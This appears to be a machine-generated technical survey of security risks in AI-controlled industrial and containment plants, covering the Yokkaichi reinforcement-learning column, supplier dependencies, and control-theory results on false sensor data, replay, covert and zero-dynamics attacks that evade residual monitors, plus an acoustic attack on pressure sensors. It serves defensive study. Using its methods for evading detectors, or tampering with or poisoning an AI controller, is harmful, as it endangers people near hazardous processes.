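# Cyber-physical security and supplier risk in AI-controlled industrial and containment systems

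## How AI controls a physical process, and who supplies the parts

Cyber-physical security is the protection of computers whose output moves something in the physical world, such as a valve, a fan or a pump. Engineers call these computers operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from office IT. Some industrial plants now leave part of the work to an AI controller, a learned model whose output changes what the equipment does. A few of those plants hold substances that would injure people if they escaped. An AI controller comes with its own data, software and suppliers, so an operator who installs one has more to protect and depends on more companies.

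### The control loop

Automated plants run on control loops, which are repeated cycles of measuring, deciding and acting. For example, in a tank that fills at an uneven rate and drains through a valve, a sensor measures the level. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the value it has to hold (say, 60% full), and calculates how far to open the valve. The valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the process. It moves, the level changes, and the sensor measures again.

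Most loops make the decision by proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, traces back to Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. Write *e* for the amount by which the reading exceeds the setpoint. The controller's output *u* is then

*u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)*

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants for each loop. Engineers call *u* the manipulated variable; for the tank it is the valve opening.

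The formula uses the sensor's reading, not the tank's true level. If the sensor reads five points low, the controller brings the reading to 60% and the tank to 65%. Every other component is working correctly, and nothing inside the loop can reveal the error.

Many plants run advanced process control (APC) above their PID loops. APC uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond, and sends setpoints to the loops. Yokogawa says that PID copes badly with several disturbances at once, and that APC copes badly with sudden vaporisation or large changes in raw material. People handle these situations by hand, and the control points that need manual help are the market for AI control. In an interview for Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), Yokogawa vice president Hiroshi Tanoguchi guessed that 50% to 70% of control points run without such help, but admitted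 that he had no accurate survey to support the figure.

### Where the machines sit

The Purdue model is the usual way to describe how a plant's computers are organized, in levels from the equipment up to the head office. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies.

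| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data |
| 1 | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and similar devices | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing, keeping a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including historians (databases of past readings) | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
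| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflow; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that drives equipment directly. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) is the software operators use to watch and command many controllers. A distributed control system (DCS) does similar work inside a single plant and usually runs the control loops as well.

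The safety system, which is not in the table, is separate equipment that forces the plant into a safe state when the process crosses a limit. It belongs beside Levels 0 and 1, preferably with its own sensors, logic and valves.

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. Commercial products fit that division. For example, Emerson (2026) added language-model agents to its process-simulation and refinery-planning software, where an engineer reads the result and decides what to do. Almost nothing in the table lets a model control a valve continuously, though a few plants have gone further.

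### What containment means

Containment means keeping a hazardous substance, organism or form of energy inside a physical boundary. The boundary consists partly of solid barriers and partly of conditions that machines have to maintain.

In a negative-pressure laboratory, fans extract more air than they supply, which keeps the room at a lower pressure than the corridor. Air therefore leaks inward through any gap, which keeps microbes inside, and filters clean the exhaust. If the extraction weakens while the supply continues, the flow can reverse even though every wall is intact. A chemical vessel's steel shell holds only while pressure, temperature and liquid level stay within its design limits. A reactor building is a thick, nearly leak-tight structure around the reactor and the last of several barriers. It depends on valves that close the pipes through its walls and on cooling that keeps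 the pressure down after an accident.

Of these three, the chemical vessel has a record of AI control. Examples are the Japanese column described below and the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents directly control acid gas removal, the step that washes hydrogen sulphide (a lethal gas) and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports first results from the companies of 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the washing chemical) and about 5% less power. The companies announced these figures while they were still evaluating the installation.

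The known AI projects in nuclear power are either further from the equipment or still plans. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes an assistant that helps staff at US plants search large volumes of documents. Idaho National Laboratory intends to build a reactor that AI systems would design and operate with minimal human intervention, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* (February 2026). Neither is an example of AI controlling a reactor building's isolation valves, which conventional automation can close. A containment laboratory's fans also need only conventional control loops, and any argument about AI control there has to rely on analogy with the chemical plants.

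### The column at Yokkaichi

The Japanese column is in Yokkaichi and separates butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons with nearly the same boiling point. It belonged to JSR Corporation until April 2022, when ENEOS bought the business and renamed it ENEOS Materials.

The column is hard to control because two valves affect both its liquid level and the balance between free waste heat and costly steam. The supply of waste heat varies, rain and snow upset the temperature, and neither the DCS nor APC kept up. Operators therefore adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura told a Yokogawa users' conference in 2026. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, reports his talk. Every account of this column comes from ENEOS and Yokogawa or from coverage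 that relies on them, so the results below are the companies' claims.

Yokogawa proposed an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). It is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a numerical reward if the result moves towards the goal or a penalty if it moves away, and gradually learns a rule that turns readings into actions. In the Chemical Processing podcast *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan says that an earlier version trained robots with many degrees of freedom. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology adapted it for industry in 2018.

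The algorithm's selling point is that it needs few learning trials. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) reports stable control of simulated distillation after about 30 trials, where conventional reinforcement learning needs a great many. Donepudi, Wicmandy and their colleagues are all from Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC. Yokogawa had earlier tried the algorithm on a training rig of three water tanks in 2019 and on a simulated vinyl acetate plant in 2020.

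The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. Engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the algorithm on it instead of on the real column. They then checked the model against live data and past operating data, including periods of trouble, and asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its instructions. Where its behaviour was hard to explain, they trained it further. Before the model was given control of the valves, operators spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing the ones they accepted into the DCS.

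The AI ran the column from 17 January to 21 February 2022, a total of 35 days or 840 hours. ENEOS had set a minimum of 30 days, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, which a Yokogawa vice president wrote, and the run ended because scheduled maintenance was due. Sakura reports no manual takeover and no product outside specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators rang several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators have since grown comfortable with it and say they learn from its unfamiliar moves. However, an operator who has learned to trust strange valve movements has lost one way of noticing a malicious one.

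After the shutdown, the test resumed and ran for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column ran stably even though outdoor temperatures differed by about 40°C between summer and winter, and that it used 40% less steam than when operators controlled its level manually. The 40% reduction is for this column only, not the plant's total steam consumption. Gopalakrishnan says the customer calculated the figure.

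On 30 March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the system. They called it the first reinforcement-learning AI that any plant had adopted for direct control, based on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics. Such a search would miss any installation that its owner had not disclosed.

The accounts disagree about which model ran during that year. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the maintenance shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. According to Yokogawa's later account from the site, a new, more stable version began running in April 2022, after Yokogawa had modified the model using ENEOS's data. Perhaps the announcement used "model" loosely. But detecting an unauthorised change requires a record of exactly which version was running on which day, and the published history of this controller does not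 include one.

By 2026 the system had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems that Sakura attributed to the model. Plant staff put its reliability at 100%, which reflects their confidence more than any measurement. The record is still good evidence that the controller copes with weather and changing feedstock, but it doesn't show how the controller would respond to deliberate interference, which none of the tests included.

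The model moves only the two valves and works within plus or minus 5% of the target level, which staff would like to reduce to about 2%. Rule-based limits outside the model constrain its output, whereas the penalties in its training only discourage it from crossing a boundary. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. The DCS alarms, the interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions hold) and the other safety equipment all remain active. The AI has not taken over PID or APC loops that already worked well. Operators can switch it off and return to ordinary DCS operation, the plant's fallback.

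### Advice, setpoints and valves

Plants give AI very different amounts of authority, and the label "AI-controlled" tends to blur them. Yokogawa's own product literature separates three grades.

At the lowest level of control, the AI proposes a value and a person decides whether to use it. Evonik, a German chemical company, works this way at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. One of its models suggests settings for a column that separates 1-butene, and operators review them before changing anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after Evonik introduced the model's dashboard in late 2024, so a model can be useful even when it only gives advice. In Singapore, Evonik is testing software from Imubit, an AI firm, in what engineers call open loop, where the model informs staff but has no connection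 to the equipment. Imubit's vice president says in GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026) that this allows an informed assessment before anyone considers going further.

At the next grade up, the AI enters setpoints itself and conventional control loops carry them out. A cement plant at Muroran in Japan probably works this way. CemNet's *Nippon Steel plant boosts efficiency with ABB automation* describes AI and a predictive model running the kiln with about 80% fewer manual interventions, and such software normally sends setpoints to the loops below it. A PID controller still operates the valve, but it will follow a bad setpoint from the model.

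The AI has the most authority when it directly sets the manipulated variable, which is the valve opening, as at Yokkaichi and Fadhili. Yokogawa's staff are inconsistent even about this arrangement. The 2022 announcement describes the AI as setting valves directly, while Donepudi and colleagues credit it with "setpoint adjustments" on the same column. An operator who buys such a system has to establish in writing whether the AI sets valves or setpoints, because that determines which checks remain between a wrong output and the process.

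Plants often move through these grades one at a time, as Yokkaichi did when people typed in the AI's recommendations for six months, and as Google did with its data-centre cooling. A security assessment from the advisory phase does not carry over to closed-loop control, because someone who knows the column no longer enters each value and could not catch a corrupted recommendation. Only the programmed limits remain as a check.

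A model's Purdue level also does not show its grade of authority. In installations like Yokkaichi's, the model runs on a dedicated computer, the Control AI Station, which Donepudi and colleagues place at "Level 2.5/3", well above the PLCs. The model's output goes to the DCS through OPC, a standard that lets programs from different makers exchange plant data, and from there down to the valves at Level 0.

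### Three routes of attack

An attacker who wants to push such a control loop into a dangerous state can falsify its sensor readings or commands, or alter the controller.

False data injection means replacing or biasing sensor readings so that the controller or the operator acts on false information. At Yokkaichi, the false data would enter between the column's instruments and the model. The model might then choose valve openings that suit the false readings but not the column's actual state. It uses more readings than a single PID loop does, including outdoor temperature, so an attacker has more inputs to falsify and the defender has more readings to check against one another. The false readings will also affect an interlock that uses the same sensor, but not one with its own sensor.

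A false command is an instruction to equipment that no authorised person or controller issued, or that someone altered in transit. It can enter on the link from the AI station to the DCS, at an operator's workstation, or between the DCS and the valves. Because it enters after the model has made its decision, a sound model does not prevent it. The rule-based limits can block it only if it enters upstream of them.

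Unauthorised model change covers any alteration of the model's training data, weights, instructions or version that the operator did not approve. AI adds this route of attack, and much of it lies outside the plant. A diagram from Donepudi and colleagues shows the life cycle of Yokogawa's commercial product. The customer sends two years of process history to an online application at Yokogawa, where software builds a simulator from the data and trains a model on that simulator. Yokogawa then sends the finished model back to the station on site. An attacker could interfere with the data, the simulator, the reward or the returning model file months before the model controls any valve. The diagram shows Yokogawa's general offering, and the work at Yokkaichi began earlier, but there too the partners exchanged data online and did not meet in person until the final debriefing.

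### The suppliers behind the loop

CISA advises owners to define responsibilities with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier, and any integrator or managed service provider. At Yokkaichi, Yokogawa fills several of these roles. It built the AI system and supplied the DCS, the OPC interface software and the data logger, and its subsidiary Omega Simulation provided the simulator. With one supplier, the parts fit together and the plant has a single contact for support. But the fallback is to stop the AI and return to the DCS, so a compromise of Yokogawa, or its withdrawal as a supplier, could affect both the AI and its fallback. A plant that buys its model from a specialist such as Imubit avoids some of that concentration, but the two suppliers may dispute which of them is responsible for a fault.

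The model developer matters mainly for the third route of attack, because it handles the training data and delivers each new version of the model. It may also be the only party that can explain why the model behaved unexpectedly.

How much the cloud provider matters depends on whether the cloud is part of the control loop. If the cloud is used only for training, an outage delays the next model but does not interrupt control. Gopalakrishnan says he would not be comfortable opening the control system all the way to a cloud application, and describes a small on-site agent that needs only its OPC connection. Yet in the same year as the 35-day run, Yokogawa (2022) and the Japanese mobile operator DOCOMO tested the same algorithm for remote control over 5G and the cloud, and Tanoguchi said in 2023 that Yokogawa would offer customers an environment for this. Under remote control, a lost connection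 interrupts control, and whoever controls the connection can access both the readings and the commands.

Chip makers are the suppliers an operator is least likely to have dealt with directly. The companies' product list for Yokkaichi does not identify a processor, but chip makers are starting to be named in other projects. Idaho National Laboratory plans to evaluate NVIDIA systems on its own premises for real-time reactor operations, and Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise have announced AI agents that would monitor control systems from computers near the equipment.

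The remaining party is the integrator, which connects the AI to the plant. At Yokkaichi, the customer and Yokogawa shared this job. The 2022 announcement lists both under engineering, and JSR evaluated the safety of the result. The integrator's settings determine which variables the AI station can write to. If those permissions extend beyond the two valves, anyone who takes over the station can change the other variables too.

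## What control theory proves about false sensor data and false commands

If an attacker makes the level sensor read 40 points low in the tank with a setpoint of 60%, the controller closes the drain valve and the water rises until the sensor reads 60%, when the true level is 100%. In general, a sensor with bias *b* (here −40) makes the level settle at 60 − *b*.

An independent switch that cuts off the inflow at 90% stops this, but a switch that relies on the false sensor does not. That sensor reads 40 percentage points low, so it shows 50% when the tank is 90% full and only 60% when the tank is full, which is too low to trigger the switch.

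Another defence is to install three sensors and have the controller use the median reading. If the true level is 60% and only one sensor wrongly reads 20%, the median is still 60%. If two sensors read 20%, the median is 20% and the tank overflows as before. Operators could notice that one sensor disagrees with the other two, but they couldn't tell from the disagreement alone which to believe.

False commands leave more evidence than false sensor data. If an attacker shuts the drain valve directly, the level rises and an uncompromised sensor reports the rise. Theorists therefore worry most about attacks that combine a false command with false readings that hide its effect.

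### The residual test

Engineers look for manipulation by comparing the readings with what the physics of the plant predicts. The usual theory uses a linear model, which Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, write as

*xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ*

*yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ*

The state *x* lists the quantities that describe the plant at step *k*; for the tank, it is only the level. The command is *u* and the sensor readings are *y*. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes on its own, *B* how commands change it, and *C* how the sensor readings depend on it. Random disturbances are *w* and measurement errors are *v*, and the model assumes that both are normally distributed.

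A Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for estimating a system's state from noisy readings, uses past readings and commands to predict the next reading. The residual is the actual reading minus this prediction. In normal operation, the residuals scatter around zero. A chi-squared test squares the residuals from the last few steps, divides them by their normal variance, adds them up and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

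Suppose that each minute 3 points of water flow into the tank and the valve is commanded to let 3 points out, so the level is predicted to stay at 60%. If a false command has shut the valve, the sensor reads 63% after a minute and the residual is 3 points.

A residual test checks whether the plant carried out its recorded commands, but not whether those commands were safe. The prediction is based on the command the monitor recorded, so a residual appears when someone alters the command between the monitor and the valve. But if the command was already wrong when the monitor recorded it, because it came from a hijacked workstation or an altered AI model, the prediction is based on the wrong command too. The valve carries out that command, the level moves as predicted, and the residual stays near zero until the overflow.

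### Biases that leave no residual

Even for false readings the test has a gap, and the proof takes only a few lines. It comes from electric grids, where a control centre combines many meter readings into one estimate of the grid's state. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from the linear relation

*z = Hx + e*

where *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* the state, *e* the ordinary meter errors, and *H* a matrix that describes the grid's layout and lines. The control centre's best estimate of the state is

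*x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz*

where *W* gives more weight to the more accurate meters. It then computes the size of the residual, ‖*z − Hx̂*‖, and suspects bad data if this exceeds a threshold *τ*.

Now let an attacker add *a* to the readings, with *a = Hc* for some non-zero *c*. This *a* is exactly the change in the readings that a real change *c* in the grid would have caused. Putting *z + Hc* into the formula gives the estimate *x̂ + c*, because the two copies of *HᵀWH* cancel. The new residual is therefore

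*(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂*

which is the old one. If the honest readings passed the test, the false readings pass too, at any threshold and however large *c* is. For a tank with three level sensors, *H* is a column of three ones, and the invisible attack shifts all three sensors by the same amount.

The attacker has to know *H* and be able to change every reading whose entry in *Hc* is not zero. In simulations on a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that compromising only 10 meters was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable. For a defender, the number of meters that respond to each state variable matters more than the total number of meters.

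In the journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) are more cautious about how practical the attack is. A grid's configuration changes often through planned maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in physically protected substations, and experienced staff might notice that something is wrong. The linear model is also an approximation that becomes less accurate in large grids, which may limit the harm.

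The same article shows that the attacker does not have to match *Hc* exactly. If *a* differs from it slightly, the residual grows by at most ‖*a − Hc*‖. Every practical test tolerates some meter error, so the attack still passes if this increase and the residual from ordinary meter error together stay within the tolerance.

### Attacks that no monitor can detect

The grid test compares readings from a single moment. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, call such a test a static monitor and prove that no static monitor can detect an attack that acts only on the process. In the tank, shutting the valve actually raises the level, so all the uncompromised sensors agree on the new value. A dynamic monitor also uses the equations of motion, as the Kalman filter does, so it can detect a rise that is inconsistent with the recorded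 commands.

A dynamic monitor has limits as well. By the definition that Pasqualetti and colleagues use, an attack is undetectable if the plant could have produced the same readings with no attack at all, starting from some other state. For a linear plant in continuous time this happens exactly when the attacker can find a signal *u* and a non-zero motion *x* such that

*ẋ = Ax + Bu*

*0 = Cx + Du*

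Here *B* and *D* represent only the parts of the process and the sensors that the attacker controls. The upper equation describes how the attack drives the plant away from its normal course. In the lower equation, the false data cancel the effect of that departure in every sensor reading. Control engineers call such motion the zero dynamics of the system.

The tank with one sensor is an example, provided that the flows in and out do not depend on the level. If the tank is at 60% and its sensor reads 40 points low, every reading matches that of a tank at 20% with an accurate sensor. The monitor can distinguish the two cases only if it has a record of the true level from before the bias began.

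That knowledge helps for a short time. If the bias appears suddenly, the first residual is −40 points and any sensible test raises an alarm. But the filter then corrects its estimate towards the reading. If it closes half the gap at each step, the residual goes from −40 to −20 to −10, and after ten steps its size is only 0.04 points. Weerakkody and colleagues prove in general that the trace of a zero-dynamics attack fades from the residual in this way. An alarm that stops by itself therefore doesn't prove that the problem has ended, and the tank may keep filling while an operator waits to see whether the alarm returns.

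In the equations, a second level sensor that the attacker cannot reach would expose the attack on the tank. The lower equation has to hold for that sensor without any false data, so nothing cancels the effect of a wrong level. Whether undetectable attacks exist depends on which channels an attacker can reach, so an engineer can check a proposed layout before anyone builds it. Pasqualetti and colleagues ran this check on models of real networks. In a simulated municipal water system, they constructed an attack that takes water from a reservoir without leaving any trace in the measurements.

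Encryption protects sensor data in transit but doesn't ensure that the measurement was correct. Weerakkody and colleagues point out that someone who tampers with a sensor's surroundings can cause a wrong measurement, which the sensor then encrypts correctly.

### Replayed readings and watermarks

An attacker can also hide without knowing any equations. In a replay attack, the attacker records the sensor readings while the plant runs normally, then plays them back to the control room while sending harmful commands. In an abstract for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, Bruno Sinopoli of Carnegie Mellon University compares this to burglars looping a security video. The Stuxnet malware used a replay, among other things, to hide its attack on uranium centrifuges in Iran.

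A replay works because a plant in steady operation looks much the same from one hour to the next. At the moment of the switch, the filter's estimate differs a little from what it was when the recording began. Whether that difference dies out depends on the filter and the controller together. If the controller computes its command from the estimate as *u = Lx̂* and the filter's correction gain is *K*, the difference gets multiplied at each step by

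*(A + BL)(I − KC)*

If this matrix is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication shrinks everything to zero, the residuals settle into the recorded pattern and the alarm sounds no more often than it did before the attack. If it is unstable, the residuals move further and further from that pattern, and the ordinary residual test detects the replay. An engineer can therefore calculate whether a given control loop has this built-in defence.

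For the others, *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) proposes countermeasures that give up some control performance to improve detection. The best known is the physical watermark, a small secret random signal that the defender adds to each command. In the tank, the drain valve would open and close by tiny random amounts, which would affect the true level. A replayed recording shows the effects of earlier valve movements, so it doesn't match a prediction based on the current watermark, and the residuals grow.

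Weerakkody and colleagues tested watermarking on a simulated process with four connected tanks, two pumps and two level sensors. They measured its effect on performance as the increase in a standard control cost, which adds up deviations from target and control effort. In one demonstration, with a false-alarm probability of 5%, the replay was detected only when a watermark was used, but the watermark raised the control cost by 30%. A stronger watermark improves detection but raises the control cost further. At Yokkaichi, staff already want to keep the level within a narrower band around its target, and a watermark would make that harder.

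In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar defend against a sensor that continuously reports false data by having the actuator add a similar random signal, whose values are hidden from the sensor. They show that the sensor then cannot introduce significant distortion without being detected. The method requires an honest actuator.

A watermark proves that the readings contain the plant's current response. It reveals an attacker who replaces the readings, but not one who adds something to the true readings, because the response is still there. In a covert attack, the attacker sends a false command, calculates how it will change the readings, and subtracts that change. For a linear plant the subtraction is perfect, because the effects of separate inputs add up. If the false command raises the tank level by 10 points, the attacker takes 10 points off the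 reading, and the rest of the signal, including the watermark, still looks right.

Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, for a linear plant, the existence of undetectable attacks does not depend on any test signal the defender injects. The attacker doesn't need to know the signal. The theorem assumes an extreme attacker, who knows every parameter of the plant and its full state at all times. Watermarks still work against replays, but the theorem means they cannot be the only protection against an insider or anyone else who has a good model of the plant.

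Weerakkody's group proposes a partial defence called a moving target. The defender connects an additional subsystem to the plant, with its own sensors, and keeps changing its behaviour according to a secret random sequence. A false command also disturbs this subsystem, but the attacker cannot calculate the effect and so cannot subtract it from the sensor readings. In the four-tank simulation, an attacker who knew the secret sequence changed the water levels considerably and stayed hidden, while one who knew only its statistics was easy to detect. The defender needs extra equipment and has another secret to protect.

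*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attackers by how much they know about the system, what they can read and what they can change. The table classifies the attacks above by the same three criteria.

| Attack | Must know the model | Must read live data | Must change | Detected by a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude bias on a sensor | No | No | One or more readings | Not needed if the jump is large |
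| Bias of the form *Hc* | Yes | No | Every reading that *Hc* affects | No, in a static test |
| Replay | No | Yes, to record it | Readings and a command | Yes |
| Zero dynamics | Yes | No | Selected readings or commands | No |
| Covert | Yes | Yes | Readings and commands | No |

The first two rows also explain why two papers seem to disagree about how much false data injection requires. *A Data-Driven Framework for Online Mitigation of False Data Injection Signals* (Lari, 2025) calls it the most common attack because it generally needs the least access, whereas Liu and colleagues stress how much their attacker needs. Lari uses the term for any alteration of a reading or control signal, but the requirements become strict only when the alteration must also pass the residual test.

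### How many false sensors a plant can tolerate

Detecting an attack is easier than recovering the system's true state despite it. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove exactly when recovery is possible. Their model has no noise, and the attacker can corrupt up to *s* sensors by any amount. The set of corrupted sensors is fixed but unknown to the defender. The state is recoverable if and only if the system remains observable after any 2*s* sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining readings, collected over time, still determine the state.

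The factor of two comes from an ambiguity. Suppose two different states, P and Q, give identical readings on all but 2*s* of the sensors. Suppose also that *s* of those remaining sensors report what they would under P, and the other *s* report what they would under Q. The true state could be P, with the second group corrupted, or Q, with the first group corrupted. Both possibilities fit all the readings, so no algorithm can choose between them.

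For the converse, suppose that two different states did fit the same data, each with at most *s* corrupted sensors. Outside those two groups, at most 2*s* sensors in all, the readings are honest in both cases. The two states would then agree on every remaining sensor, so the state would not be observable from them. In symbols, for every non-zero state *x*, more than 2*s* sensors must give a non-zero reading at some point in

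*Cx, CAx, …, CAᵀ⁻¹x*

where the exponent runs to one less than the number of time steps *T*. Waiting longer than *n* steps, where *n* is the number of quantities in the state, does not help.

This generalizes the median vote. With three sensors on one tank, any one is enough to determine the level if the other two are removed, so the tank can tolerate one false sensor (*s* = 1). To tolerate two, it would need five sensors. For *p* sensors, the limit is the largest whole number below *p*/2, and Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all linear systems reach it.

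"Almost all" here refers to systems whose matrices are picked at random, so that every quantity affects every other. The result may not hold for real plants, whose matrices contain many exact zeros because many quantities don't affect each other. For example, if three separate tanks have one sensor each, removing any sensor leaves its tank unmeasured, so the system can't tolerate even one false sensor. Each plant therefore needs its own calculation, and a straightforward check may have to examine every subset of sensors, about a million for 20 sensors. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data is also too slow in general, and the faster method that Fawzi's group proposes works only under stricter conditions.

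Under the theorem, an attack on a sensor's communication link counts as an attack on the sensor. If three sensors send their readings through one gateway, a single intrusion can corrupt all three. An operator using the 2*s* rule should therefore count independent paths to the controller. Three transmitters from one supplier that share a software flaw may also offer much less protection than three independent ones.

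Fawzi's group also show that if any control law can stabilise a linear plant despite attacks on its sensors, the plant's state can also be estimated despite those attacks. An AI controller, however capable, therefore cannot make up for too few uncompromised sensors in such a plant. Engineers can, however, raise a plant's tolerance to attacks by redesigning a local control loop, as long as that loop has sensor connections that the attacker cannot reach.

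### The cost of alarms

Nearly all of these defences depend on a threshold that somebody has to choose. A monitor that runs one test a second with a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 864 false alarms a day, or one every 100 seconds, even when nobody is attacking the plant. No control room could investigate them all, and staff would soon stop trying.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes attacks harder to detect. If the residual is a single number with a normal distribution, a 1% false alarm rate corresponds to a threshold of about 2.6 standard deviations, and one false alarm a day corresponds to about 4.4. An attack that shifts the residual by one standard deviation triggers an alarm in about one test in 17 at the lower threshold and about one in 2,800 at the higher one.

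Over a day, those rare detections add up to about 31 alarms instead of one. An operator who counts alarms, or uses a test that accumulates evidence, could notice a small bias that no single test would reveal. But this works only while the bias keeps showing up in the residual. In the one-sensor tank, it stops showing up because the filter adjusts to the false level.

Published detection rates can be hard to compare because the false-alarm rates behind them differ. The replay demonstration by Weerakkody and colleagues used a false-alarm probability of 5%, which at one test a second would mean 4,320 false alarms a day. For the moving target, they set it at one in ten million, or about one false alarm every 116 days at the same test frequency. A plant operator needs both the false-alarm rate and the number of tests to interpret a detection rate.

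*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) gives a formula for a detection threshold that keeps false alarms rare with high probability, without requiring full knowledge of the noise distribution. This guarantee covers attackers who act intermittently. The guarantee against missed attacks applies only when the false data exceed a minimum energy, so small biases can go undetected.

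### Which assumptions fail for an AI controller

None of these theorems is about a learned controller, but several apply to one unchanged. Both Pasqualetti's and Fawzi's groups leave the legitimate commands out of their equations, because a known command does not affect what a monitor can detect or recover. Their results therefore hold whether a PID formula or a neural network chose the valve opening, as long as the monitor receives the actual value. The replay result also applies to a learned controller that acts only on current readings, because Weerakkody and colleagues state that a replay stays hidden when the command is any function of those readings.

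Results that depend on the form of the controller are less certain to hold for a learned one. Das and colleagues assume that the command is a fixed matrix times the state, and their detector requires knowledge of how the plant and controller behave together. A learned controller is usually nonlinear, and retraining changes it. A detector tuned to last year's version could raise false alarms or miss attacks, which is another reason to record exactly which version is running. The usual argument that a watermark cannot destabilise the loop also assumes a linear controller, so engineers would have to test how a learned one reacts to the added noise.

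Lari objects that methods restricted to linear systems may be unrealistic, since many real systems behave nonlinearly. The objection is especially relevant here because plants tend to buy AI control for processes that conventional methods handle badly, as at Yokkaichi. A linear monitor is likely to predict such a process poorly, and its errors enlarge the residuals even when there is no attack, so the operator has to raise the threshold again. Nonlinearity also makes covert attacks harder, because an attack that relies on a linear calculation no longer perfectly cancels its own effect on the sensor readings.

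Lari instead proposes learning a sensor's normal behaviour from data, estimating the false signal from the prediction error, and correcting the commands accordingly. He demonstrates this in simulations of mobile robots. Such a detector needs no equations of the plant, but there is no proof of what it will miss, so only experiments can show how easily an attacker can evade it.

The theory assumes that both sides know a model of the plant, which the defender needs to predict the readings and the attacker needs for every stealthy attack except the replay. Secrecy used to give the defender some advantage, as Liu and colleagues argue for the grid, but an AI project can weaken that advantage. An intruder at the supplier could get much of the knowledge the theory assumes from the simulator that Yokogawa builds from a customer's process history, or from the history itself, without breaking into the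 plant.

The assumptions about noise are also optimistic. Weerakkody's group assume that noise is normally distributed. Das and colleagues allow any noise whose extreme values are at least as rare as in a normal distribution, but they require it to be independent from one step to the next. Disturbances like the weather at Yokkaichi are neither independent nor reliably small, and they can produce clusters of false alarms just when the operators are busiest.

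Finally, in these models the attacker is outside the controller and adds false signals to its inputs or outputs. If the controller itself is corrupt, whether through poisoned training data or a substituted model file, the monitor accepts its commands as legitimate and the plant responds as predicted, so neither more sensors nor a watermark will expose the problem. The independent switch at 90% still works because it is triggered by the water level, regardless of who ordered the valve to close.

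## Experiments on sensors, commands and attack detectors

The theorems assume that an attacker can change a reading. Experiments can test whether an attacker can do so on particular equipment, and how far the process moves before anyone gets an alarm. The experiment most relevant to containment concerns the negative-pressure laboratory.

### A pressure sensor in a containment room

US guidance requires the air pressure in a negative-pressure room to stay at least 2.5 pascals (Pa) below that of the corridor, a difference of about a forty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Sensors that can measure such a small difference usually have a very flexible diaphragm, which sound also moves. Barua, Achamyeleh and Al Faruque (2022), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, tested whether sound played close to the sensor's opening could falsify its reading.

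Researchers bench-tested eight industrial pressure sensors from five manufacturers, and six gave false readings. Five of the six were differential sensors, the type used in containment rooms. The two that did not respond are designed for pressures thousands of times higher, so they would not be used in these rooms. *Hospital and laboratory biocontainment facilities vulnerable to terrorist attack* (2022), UC Irvine's announcement of the work, says all eight were susceptible, but the paper's results don't support that.

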